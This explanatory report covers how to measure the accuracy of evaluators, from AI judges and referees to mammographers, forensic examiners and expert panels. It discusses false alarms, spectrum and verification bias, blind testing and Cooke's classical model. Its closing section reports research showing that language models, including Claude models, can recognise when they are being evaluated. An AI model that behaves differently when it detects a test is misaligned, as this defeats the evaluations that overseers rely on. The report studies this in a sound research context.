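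Nguyen's team reports that users of a public version of OpenAIReview saw 27,587 comments and voted on only 690 of them, with 407 likes and 283 dislikes. A language model sorted the disliked comments by likely reason, classing 109 as false alarms and 49 as trivial. People who vote may not be typical, and authors may dislike a valid criticism, so these votes can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate. The team also found that GPT-5.5 made an average of 22 comments on papers that had been rejected or scored badly, and 16 on papers that had received awards, high scores or many citations. The number of comments therefore reflects quality to some extent, but 16 is a lot for some of the best-regarded papers in the field.

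McAleese's team measured false alarms more directly by asking contractors whether each critique contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. Both were much more common in the models' critiques than in human ones. CriticGPT produced fewer of both than ChatGPT, and people working with CriticGPT produced fewer than CriticGPT alone. Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, because a longer list is more likely to include the right item. A tester who ranked critics only by how many planted errors they caught would reward long lists.

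A tester can avoid this by including sound, unaltered papers. The editor with OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts could take those with a Lean proof, plant an error in half of them and leave the others alone. Any claim that an unaltered proof is wrong would then be a false alarm, unless the statement checked by the computer differs from the one in the paper. Psychology and medicine have no equivalent of Lean, so experts would have to check the critic's comments one by one.

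## Case difficulty and the makeup of the test set

FLAWS, a benchmark of errors planted in research papers, excludes easy errors, which lowered the critics' scores. Any score depends on the mix of cases. Medical researchers studied the resulting bias, called spectrum bias, long before anyone tested AI judges, because diagnostic tests that did well in early research often disappointed doctors later.

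### Spectrum bias in diagnostic tests

In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a diagnostic test will look too good if researchers try it on too narrow a range of patients. They gave two examples of tests that had seemed promising at first but later disappointed: a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that doctors had hoped would reveal bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection.

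Suppose researchers try a bowel cancer test on patients with large tumours and on healthy volunteers. Large tumours are easy to detect, and healthy volunteers rarely have the other illnesses that cause false alarms. The measured sensitivity and specificity will therefore be too high for the patients doctors would test, who include people with small tumours and people with other bowel complaints. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains that many conditions run along a scale from clearly absent to clearly present. A test with some random error will mostly misclassify people near the dividing line, so its accuracy depends on how many such people the researchers included. Some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias", because a figure measured on a narrow group is correct for that group and misleads only when applied to another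 group.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for ruptured silicone breast implants is a later example. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a pooled analysis found that accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms of a rupture than in the comparison studies. A percentage could hardly rise that much, so the figure probably refers to the *diagnostic odds ratio*:

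sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity) × specificity / (1 − specificity)

A scan with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. Dividing by 14 gives 5.8, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 71% each. A scan that misses one rupture in ten among patients with symptoms might therefore miss nearly three in ten among other patients.

People who judge cases by eye have the same problem. American police forces train some officers to recognise drug use by examining a suspect, and *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reviews the research behind the method. In a laboratory study by Bigelow, officers were less accurate at spotting people who had taken a lower dose, for every drug tested at more than one dose. But the highlighted results were for doses three and six times the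 usual prescription. A field study by Compton included only arrested drivers whose impairment was obvious on a quick examination. Neither study's results are a good guide to how officers would judge a driver who had taken an ordinary dose.

### One evaluator, two scores

Suppose an evaluator is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. Her overall accuracy is

share of easy cases × 95% + share of hard cases × 60%

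An evaluator who gets 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard cases right scores 91.5% on a test set with 90% easy cases. If only 40% of her real work is easy, she gets 74% of it right. The table also includes a second evaluator, who is slightly worse on easy cases and much better on hard ones.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 95% | 90% |
| Hard cases | 60% | 75% |
| **Test set, 90% easy** | **91.5%** | **88.5%** |
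| **Real work, 40% easy** | **74%** | **81%** |

An institution that picked the higher scorer would pick the wrong person. It can avoid this by scoring easy and hard items separately and weighting each score by the share of such items in the real work. The last row shows the resulting figures.

Reweighting needs enough hard items with known answers. A test set of 100 items that are 90% easy has only ten hard ones. If A gets six of those right, her true accuracy on hard cases could be from about 26% to 88%, and her reweighted score from about 54% to 91%. A tester who knows the mix in the real work should collect more labels for hard cases. The reweighted score is most precise when each group's number of labels is proportional to its share of the work times √(*a*(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the evaluator's accuracy on that group. For A, that means splitting the same 100 labels into about 23 easy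 items and 77 hard ones, which narrows the range for her reweighted score to roughly 66% to 82%.

Iyengar (2026) shows in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* how far off an unweighted average can be. He studied systems in which one model writes many answers to a question, AI judges accept or reject each one, and the system submits an accepted answer. He wanted to predict how much the success rate on GPQA's science questions would rise if nine judges voted on each answer instead of one.

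| Answers written per question | Actual gain | Prediction from the judges' average error rates | Prediction from their rates on each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 points | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 3.3 points | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 4.8 points | 10.0 | 4.6 |

The forecast based on average error rates failed because the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. Using each question's own rates corrected it, but only because Iyengar had labelled answers to hard questions as well as easy ones.

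### Why gold sets lean towards easy cases

Test makers often drop items on which experts disagree, and builders of hidden test items for annotators have found it hard to make items that are typical and also have certain answers. Figures from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) show how dropping disputed items can raise a score. The researchers had ten AI judges, each in six configurations, decide whether 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam matched the official answers, which the judges could see. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. All 60 configurations agreed on 429 items, and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124. The researchers settled the remaining 47 by hand, and on those the judges were right only about 64% of the time.

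Without the 47 disputed items, the average would have been about 99%, because those items make up 8% of the set but account for about four-fifths of the mistakes. Even the actual average of 96.5% may be too high. For the other 553 items, the researchers took the judges' own majority verdict as the correct answer, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would be scored as correct.

Gold sets can also skew toward easy cases because of where testers look for them. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies that recruit sick and well people separately tend to choose people whose condition is more clear-cut than it is in practice. An editor who builds a gold set from withdrawn mathematical preprints and computer-checked proofs does much the same. Unclear cases can be common. In a random population sample of 856 people tested for Covid antibodies,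 241 (28%) had intermediate readings on the laboratory test that served as the answer key. The researchers removed those 241 to illustrate spectrum bias (*Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*).

### Cases that nobody checks

The evaluator's verdict often determines which cases get verified, as with the radiologist whose hospital biopsied only the women she flagged. Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*.

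Colin Begg and Robert Greenes devised the usual correction. For each test result, it finds the share of checked people who were ill and applies that share to the unchecked people with the same result. Suppose a referee judges 1,000 manuscripts, flagging 200 and passing 800. Experts check all the flagged manuscripts but only 80 of those that passed.

| Referee's verdict | Manuscripts | Flawed | Sound |
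|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all checked | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Passed and checked | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Passed, not checked (estimated) | 720 | 36 | 684 |

From the checked manuscripts alone, the referee's sensitivity is 160/164, or 98%, and his specificity is 76/116, or 66%. The correction assumes that the 720 unchecked passes were flawed at the same 5% rate as the checked ones. This lowers his estimated sensitivity to 160/200, or 80%, and raises his estimated specificity to 760/800, or 95%. In real data on needle biopsies for breast cancer, the correction lowered estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86% and barely changed specificity, according to *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*.

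The correction assumes that among cases with the same verdict, the checked ones are as likely to be flawed as the unchecked ones. If the experts checked only short manuscripts, and 10% of the unchecked passes were flawed, the referee's true sensitivity would be about 68%. The assumption holds if the experts choose the 80 at random. Even then, the estimate is based on four flawed manuscripts, so sampling error alone means the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 62% to 94%. In simulations reported in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, such methods were inadequate when the test missed few of the checked cases.

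### How much accuracy falls on harder cases

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, without access to the correct answers. They graded each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. As problems got harder, the checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers, so their specificity fell. One cause was that checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections.

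The checkers' sensitivity depended on which model had written the answer, and did not vary consistently with the difficulty of the problem. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger checkers, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong models write coherent arguments that are wrong. Iyengar reports the same pattern for automatic tests of computer programs. Tests from a standard benchmark passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A tester who collects errors from older models will therefore probably overstate how many of the newer models' errors a judge would catch.

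Better checkers were more accurate on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics, however, the average of sensitivity and specificity levelled off at about 65%, even for checkers that were very good at mathematics. On hard logical reasoning, the checkers did worse than chance. The checkers were all models that are now old, and current judges would probably score higher on the same answers.

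Choosing the better of two texts is harder when they are close in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) gave six small AI judges pairs of school texts in both orders and counted how often each judge's verdict stayed the same. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs that human ratings placed furthest apart in readability, but on only 66% of the closest pairs. All six judges were less consistent on close pairs, both for these texts and for a set of student essays. These results measure consistency, which is easier to achieve than accuracy.

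Human raters are also unreliable on close pairs. A common model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each text *i* a strength θ*ᵢ* and sets the probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* at

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*)))

Raters choose the stronger text 95% of the time when the strengths differ by 3, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. Even a judge who knew the exact strengths would match a single rater's verdict on only 62% of the closer pairs. Brocai and Becker conclude that mistakes on close pairs matter little when ranking many texts, because swapping two near-equals barely changes the ranking. That is reasonable for essays, but a sound proof and a proof with one subtle gap may look almost the same, and an editor cannot treat confusing them as a minor mistake. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that their point matters less in practice where answers are objectively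 right or wrong.

Human accuracy on factual questions also falls steeply as the questions get more complex. *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction* (2025) had annotators answer questions about banks' public disclosures and used agreement as its measure of accuracy. Without AI help, annotators agreed on 66.7% of simple questions, 61.3% of medium ones and 34.5% of complex ones. An interactive AI tool raised agreement by 23 points on simple questions but by only 6 on complex ones, though these groups averaged only about 50 responses each. Testing the tool mainly on simple questions would have greatly overstated its value for complex ones.

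### Sorting cases whose answers are unknown

A tester who reweights by difficulty has to sort the real work into easy and hard cases before anyone knows the answers. The evaluator's own confidence may not help with this. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), AI judges comparing a good search result with a bad one called a tie in 24% to 45% of cases. One judge, a Gemma model, reported an average confidence of 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

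Experts could sort the cases instead, but what is hard for people may be easy for an AI judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that, in ratings of summaries, how hard a case was for people correlated only weakly with how hard it was for AI judges. AI judges had more trouble with consistency, and people had more trouble with coherence. An AI judge could therefore score about the same on the "easy" and "hard" items of a set sorted by human difficulty, which would hide the cases where it fails.

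Another option is to train a classifier to predict whether a model knows the answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained one on a single set of science questions, and it worked to some degree on other subjects and difficulty levels. That may be enough for sending doubtful cases to a person, but probably not for estimating accuracy.

### Learning from easy cases

If hard cases have no labels, a tester can only extrapolate from easier ones. Most research on such extrapolation concerns training. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* means that a model trained on easy examples does well on hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), training on easy data gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard data gave, though the share may start to fall when the gap in difficulty becomes large. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024)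 trained evaluators on easy mathematics problems and then used them to score solutions to hard ones.

These results are encouraging for building an evaluator but much less useful for estimating its accuracy, because an evaluator trained on easy cases can do nearly as well on hard ones as any evaluator could and still be wrong half the time. The researchers also needed correct answers to the hard questions to measure the transfer, so their evidence covers only questions that people could label.

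Hard cases also help only if their labels are good. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems whose answers were either easy or hard to check. The hard-to-check problems gave better results when a language model marked the answers during training (43.4% against 41.2%), but worse results when a rule-based program did (35.7% against 39.6%), because the program marked the easy-to-check answers more accurately.

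There is some evidence that judging gets harder more slowly than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models write solutions to frontier mathematics problems and then check their own steps. On most problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. But a model that approved every step would judge correctly the same share it got right, so a higher share shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

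### When some cases can never be labelled

Suppose an evaluator is right on 90% of the cases that somebody can label, and 30% of the cases can never be labelled. If *x* is her accuracy on the unlabelled cases, her overall accuracy is

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × *x*

Since *x* can be anything from 0% to 100%, the overall figure can be anything from 63% to 93%. A thousand more gold items would make the 90% estimate more precise, but only an assumption about *x* can narrow the 30-point range.

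| Assumption about the unlabelled cases | Accuracy on them | Overall accuracy | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 63% to 93% | |
| They are like the labelled cases | 90% | 90% | Nobody can label them because they are harder |
| The evaluator does no better on them | 0% to 90% | 63% to 90% | They lack labels for some reason other than difficulty |
| The evaluator does at least as well as a coin flip | 50% to 100% | 78% to 93% | Wrong work that looks convincing |
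| Accuracy declines steadily with difficulty | 74% | 85% | A sudden collapse |

The last row is a hypothetical example in which the labelled cases fall into three equal groups of increasing difficulty, the evaluator scores 98%, 90% and 82% on them, and the unlabelled cases are one step harder.

Three points on a line are not enough to show that accuracy will keep declining steadily as cases get harder. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), models answered three kinds of legal question about how cases differ. All of them got 100% on the simplest kind, and GPT-5 did best on the next with 92%. A straight line through GPT-5's two scores would predict 84% on the hardest kind, but no model scored above 34%. Scores on the easier questions did not predict this drop, but the test measured solving rather than judging, and the hardest questions required the models to combine everything from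 the earlier ones, so the result does not mean that judges' accuracy usually drops this sharply.

The checkers studied by Zhou and colleagues did worse than chance on hard logical reasoning, so even assuming coin-flip accuracy can be too optimistic. The risk is greatest when the work comes from a strong writer. A checker that rejects 17% of wrong answers will be right on only 17% of a batch in which every answer is wrong.

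Choosing between two evaluators requires a weaker assumption than estimating the accuracy of one. Suppose 70% of the cases are labelled, and A is right on 90% of those while B is right on 80%. That gives A a 7-point lead overall, so B would be better overall only if B beat A by more than about 23 points on the unlabelled cases. An editor may be willing to rule that out for two referees with similar training. She would have less reason to rule it out for a human referee and an AI judge, since different cases are hard for each.

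Testers can sometimes check an assumption of this kind on substitute cases. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that do safety research which people cannot reliably judge. They point out that nobody can directly measure how well skill carries over to tasks that nobody can evaluate, and suggest using research problems that were settled after an AI system's training data ended, or tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot. An editor could likewise give referees manuscripts that were in doubt two years ago and have since been resolved. These manuscripts may still be easier than the ones that nobody will ever resolve.

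## Whether test scores carry over to real work

Manuscripts that were in doubt two years ago would make a more realistic test for the editor's referees, but the referees would still know they were being tested. They might read more carefully than usual, or less carefully because no real paper depends on the verdict. Researchers can find out whether test scores carry over to ordinary work by measuring the same people on the same kind of task in both settings. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where programmes test their readers and also record which women turn out to have cancer.

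### Mammographers on test sets and in the clinic

A screening reader looks at mammograms, X-ray images of the breasts, from women without symptoms and decides which women to recall for further examination. Fewer than one in a hundred of the women screened has cancer, so a reader may work for years before anyone can measure her sensitivity, the share of cancers she detects. Most American facilities also have no way to trace the cancers she missed. A test set of old mammograms with known outcomes gives an estimate much sooner.

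*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared test scores with clinical results for 83 American radiologists. Each read one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them read a fifth set two years later. The researchers used a *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the test and the clinic put the radiologists in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

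The largest comparison of test scores with clinical work, *The relationship between mammography readers real-life performance and performance in a test-set*, covers 452 readers in England's national screening programme. They regularly take a test called PERFORMS, in sets of 60 difficult cases. Smaller comparisons include one by Rutter and Taplin in 2000 and *Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings correlate well* (2015), which compares the scores of 20 Australian radiologists with two years of clinical audit data.

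| Readers | Mammograms in the test | Correlation for finding cancers | Correlation for clearing healthy women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 American radiologists, 2000 | 113, 30 with cancer | none detectable | 0.41 |
| 20 Australian radiologists, 2015 | 60, 20 with cancer | 0.30 to 0.57, depending on the measure | none detectable |
| 83 American radiologists, 2017, all sets | 109 or 110, 15 or 30 with cancer | 0.15 | 0.14 |
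| The same study, two sets with few but subtle cancers | 109 or 110, 15 with cancer | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 452 English readers | at least five sets of 60, about 35% with cancer | 0.18 | 0.15 (recall rate) |

The correlations are mostly positive but usually weak. The English researchers call their correlation of 0.18 strong, but it means that test scores account for about 3% of the variation in how many cancers readers find.

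Miglioretti's team got its best results from test sets with few cancers, many of them hard to see. Obvious cancers do little to distinguish good radiologists from weaker ones, because nearly everyone finds them. The researchers could not explain why fewer cancers should help, and the result may be chance, since they compared many small groups. In one set with 30 cancers, the correlation between sensitivity on the test and in practice was −0.51 among 15 radiologists. Taken literally, that would mean radiologists who found more of the cancers on the test tended to find a smaller share of them in practice.

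Low correlations are also weaker evidence against test sets than they seem, because both measurements contain a lot of luck. If *r* is the correlation between true ability on the test and true ability in the clinic, researchers will on average observe

*r* × √(reliability of the test score × reliability of the clinical figure)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. Suppose radiologists' true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points in both settings. In Miglioretti's data the average radiologist caught 87% of cancers in practice, and the clinical figure for the first four sets came from an average of 26 cancers, so luck alone adds a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. On a test with 15 cancers and an average sensitivity of 69%, luck adds about 12 points. The reliabilities are then 0.60 and 0.31, and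 the highest correlation the researchers could expect is √(0.60 × 0.31), or about 0.43, even if *r* were 1. Luck does not explain everything, though. A test with 30 cancers should raise that ceiling to about 0.53, yet the sets with 30 cancers gave correlations near zero.

The English programme uses its test mainly to find readers who may need help. It marks a reader as an outlier if her score is far below her colleagues' scores. In real screening, outliers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women and the other readers found 7.9, while both groups recalled about the same share of women. For someone who reads 4,500 cases in three years, the minimum the researchers required, that difference is about three cancers. A second reader also checks each case and may catch some of the cancers an outlier misses. The test therefore gives the programme a reason to review an outlier's work, but it would be poor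 grounds for dismissing her.

### The same mammograms in both settings

Radiologists' test scores are hard to compare with their clinical performance because the cases in the two settings differ. Some researchers have therefore had radiologists read the same images in both.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read at work, mixed with others that none of them had read. The radiologists had done better in the clinic and had differed less from each other there. A test may therefore exaggerate the differences between readers as well as understate their skill. But Miglioretti's team got different results when it compared test readings with the original clinical readings of the same images. Sensitivity was about the same in both settings (72% to 83% on the test, 73% to 83% in the clinic), while specificity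 was higher on the test (62% to 69%, compared with 47% to 62%). Other radiologists had made 80% of the original readings, so this compares settings rather than individuals.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, gave ten Australian readers 200 of their own past cases each. They measured agreement between the clinical and test verdicts with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when the verdicts match perfectly. Agreement was 0.72 when readers took the test in their own clinic and 0.73 when they took it in a laboratory. It was 0.69 for readers who did not have the woman's earlier mammograms for comparison. Five other readers, who read one set twice under the same laboratory conditions, agreed with themselves at 0.77. Readers' test verdicts therefore matched their clinical verdicts almost as closely as repeated test readings matched each other.

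Soh's team also found that readers did somewhat better on the test than in the clinic. The team suggests that test conditions may inflate sensitivity, but the way it chose the cases is a more likely cause. It aimed to give each reader ten cancers she had caught and ten she had missed, so her clinical sensitivity on the set was 50% by design. Some of those misses were bad luck, and she would probably catch a few of them on a second reading. The five other readers caught 70% of the cancers in one such set on both readings, although the reader it came from had originally missed half. Because of this effect, called *regression to the mean*, an evaluator will probably improve on a test built from her known mistakes even if she has learned nothing.

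### Looking for something rare

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided this problem by using cases that were new to the readers in the clinic. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, one at a time and under fictitious names, to the routine work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. No radiologist reported noticing. The added cases raised the share of women with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session lasting about three hours.

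| | Hidden in routine work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that somebody had missed in routine work.

The researchers propose that people searching for something rare want more evidence before they report it. This is usually sensible because an ambiguous shadow is more likely to be harmless when cancer is rare. If so, radiologists see as well as ever but set a higher threshold, so they miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Gur, 14 radiologists read chest images at five rates of disease. The rate did not affect how well they told sick patients from healthy ones, but it did affect their confidence.

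Signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability from her threshold, gives a rough check. It measures ability as

*d*′ = *z*(share of cancers caught) − *z*(share of healthy women recalled)

where *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. In routine work *d*′ was 0.52 + 0.84 = 1.37 (rounded), and in the laboratory it was 1.17 + 0.61 = 1.79. If only the threshold had changed, the two would be equal. With the laboratory's *d*′ and the clinic's 20% false alarms, the radiologists would have missed 17% of the cancers and not 30%. So the threshold explains perhaps a third of the gap, and the rest could come from tiredness, haste or chance. With only 50 cancers, chance alone could account for the difference in *d*′. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because radiologists had more reason to try hard when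 they thought a real patient was waiting.

A test on which half the cases are positive can greatly overstate how much an evaluator will catch at work. Likewise, a referee who knows that four of her ten test manuscripts contain a flaw will probably look harder than one who meets a flawed proof once a year. Not telling referees how many manuscripts are flawed may not help. Miglioretti's radiologists knew that their sets contained extra cancers, and any reader would notice this after a few cases. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could regularly hide cases with known answers in routine work to check their readers, as data-labelling firms do with gold items.

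### Declared and blind tests in forensic laboratories

To keep their accreditation, crime laboratories must regularly give their examiners proficiency tests, usually with samples prepared by a commercial vendor. The examiners know they are being tested, and the packaging and paperwork look nothing like those in a real case. *Blind testing in firearms* cites researchers who found that such tests are too easy and that analysts may behave differently while taking them. Both problems would make examiners look more accurate than they are in casework.

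In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended *blind* proficiency testing, in which examiners don't know which cases are tests. In a 2016 report on methods that compare patterns such as fingerprints and marks on bullets, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology called for laboratories to measure how often examiners err on samples of known origin and to move towards blind testing. It accepted that requiring blind testing everywhere was not yet realistic.

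The Houston Forensic Science Center, one of the largest American crime laboratories, tests its staff by mixing fake cases into their real work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff studied the way each section receives evidence so that they could make the fake cases look real. The programme covers toxicology, seized drugs, firearms, fingerprints, forensic biology, and digital and audio-visual evidence, and it runs alongside the declared tests. Because a fake case goes through the whole laboratory, it can also reveal mistakes in handling and paperwork that a vendor's sample would not. *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, an overview of a collection that opens with an article by the laboratory's director, Peter Stout, lists blind testing among the laboratory's operating challenges. One difficulty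 is that someone has to invent a plausible crime for every item.

The cost of blind tests limits how precisely they can measure one examiner's error rate. An examiner who makes no mistakes in ten blind cases could still have a true error rate as high as 31%. That upper limit falls to 3.6% after 100 cases without a mistake, and to 1.2% after 300. A laboratory can reach 300 by pooling its examiners' cases, which gives a court evidence about the laboratory as a whole but hides a weak examiner.

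Testers also have to decide how to score inconclusive answers, such as a firearms examiner's report that she cannot tell whether two bullets came from the same gun. Suppose she makes 50 blind comparisons, gets 30 right and calls the other 20 inconclusive. Her error rate is zero if inconclusive answers don't count as errors and 40% if they do. An examiner who knows that a vendor designed the samples may also guess that each has a clear answer, and so call fewer inconclusive than she would in casework.

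Houston runs both declared and blind tests, so it could compare its examiners' results on the two. Published comparisons are hard to find. Declared tests plausibly inflate accuracy, and the radiology results give this some support, but nobody seems to have established by how much.

### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts sometimes need a number that nobody can measure, such as how often a new kind of valve will fail. They ask several experts, usually chosen for their credentials, and combine their answers. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting each expert by their score on a known-answer test taken in the same sitting. His method, the *classical model*, has become a standard way to combine expert estimates.

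The analyst first prepares *seed questions*, whose answers she knows and the experts do not, on the same subject as the real question. For every question, an expert gives the values that she thinks the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert judges her own uncertainty well, the truth will fall in the bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

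The *calibration score* measures how far the results depart from that pattern. Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *pᵢ* the intended share for band *i*, and *sᵢ* the share of true answers that actually fell there. The discrepancy is

*D* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

and the calibration score is

*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* × *D*)

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. In words, *C* is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

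An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, which would be useless. The *information score* therefore rewards narrow ones. If *rᵢ* is the share of the whole plausible range that lies in band *i*, the score for one question is

*I* = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*)

and the analyst averages it over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, or zero if *C* falls below a cut-off. In the invented example below, three experts answer ten seed questions, and each gives ranges of the same width throughout.

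| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bands | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Typical values given, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 | 45, 50, 55 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.187 | 0.116 | 0.003 |
| **Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05** | **62%** | **38%** | **0%** |

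Expert C sounds the most certain but gets zero weight, because the true value fell outside C's range six times out of ten. Suppose the analyst asks how likely the valve is to fail within a year, and A, B and C's answers imply chances of 20%, 2% and 1%. The weighted estimate is 0.62 × 20% + 0.38 × 2%, or about 13%. A plain average would be about 8%.

Cooke and Goossens tested the scores on teachers and students at a technical training institution, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). On technical questions, the teachers scored significantly better on both calibration and information. The scores therefore reflect expertise, although in this case job titles would also have identified the experts.

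### Do the weights help on new questions?

Luck alone can give equally good experts very different weights. Because *C* is a probability of this kind, a perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1. If two such experts give equally narrow ranges, one gets at least twice the other's weight about half the time, and at least ten times the weight about one time in ten. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's point that equal weights avoid this uncertainty.

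Calibration scores are also less reliable when seed questions are related. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) considers seed questions whose answers share a common cause, as several energy prices might in the same year. If that cause takes an unusual value, the true answers can all fall in the same band of an expert's estimates, and a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score for missing a single surprise. The paper also notes older criticisms, by Clemen and by Flandoli and colleagues, that the experts' weights depend on which seed questions the analyst picks and that the calibration score is not a *proper scoring rule*. Under a proper scoring rule, an expert does best on average by stating what she believes, so an expert who understood the calibration score might gain by reporting something else.

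Robert Clemen's main challenge in 2008 was whether weights based on experts' answers to seed questions would work on other questions. Early comparisons had shown the weighted combination beating a plain average, but they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours the weights. Clemen instead left out one seed question at a time, set the weights on the others and tested the combination on the missing one. The weighted combination no longer had a clear advantage. His procedure is somewhat harsh on the weighted combination, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight for the test on that question.

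Abigail Colson and Cooke responded in 2017 by analyzing 33 studies done since 2006. They used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the experts' weights, tested the weights on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted combination beat the plain average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen less than once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

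The weights improved precision. On the held-out questions, the weighted combination was about twice as informative as the plain average, but its calibration score was only about 75% as high. The weighted combination scores higher overall when the two measures are multiplied, which is also how the classical model sets its weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* criticises an earlier comparison by Cooke and Goossens for scoring the same way, because this may favour Cooke's method. Colson and Cooke dealt with the reuse of questions but kept the formula. An analyst who needs a narrow estimate has good reason to use the weights, while one who mainly fears being surprised might reasonably prefer the plain average.

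The test also measures only whether performance on some seed questions, whose answers are known, carries over to other seed questions. Performance may not carry over to the real question, which nobody can answer yet. For example, an expert who judges her uncertainty well about last year's failure rates may be overconfident about a valve that no one has built.

### AI models that recognise a test

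Some of the reasons people behave differently on a test don't apply to an AI judge. It doesn't get tired, and if it reads each case separately, it can't learn how rare the flawed ones are. The rarity effect should therefore arise only if the tester puts many cases into one prompt or mentions the expected rate. But language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

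*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews early evidence that language models can recognise when they are being tested. While searching a text for information, Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, spontaneously reasoned that it was being tested. The later Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend, and often identified their exact purpose.

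Models appear to differ greatly in how often they mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly models' answers to factual questions showed awareness of a test. The ratings clustered at 0 and around 98. About 97% of answers from a Qwen model got 0, while most answers from versions of Olmo 3 that had further training after the initial stage got high ratings. GPT-5.4 was told that the answers came from an evaluation, which may have made it more likely to see signs of awareness.

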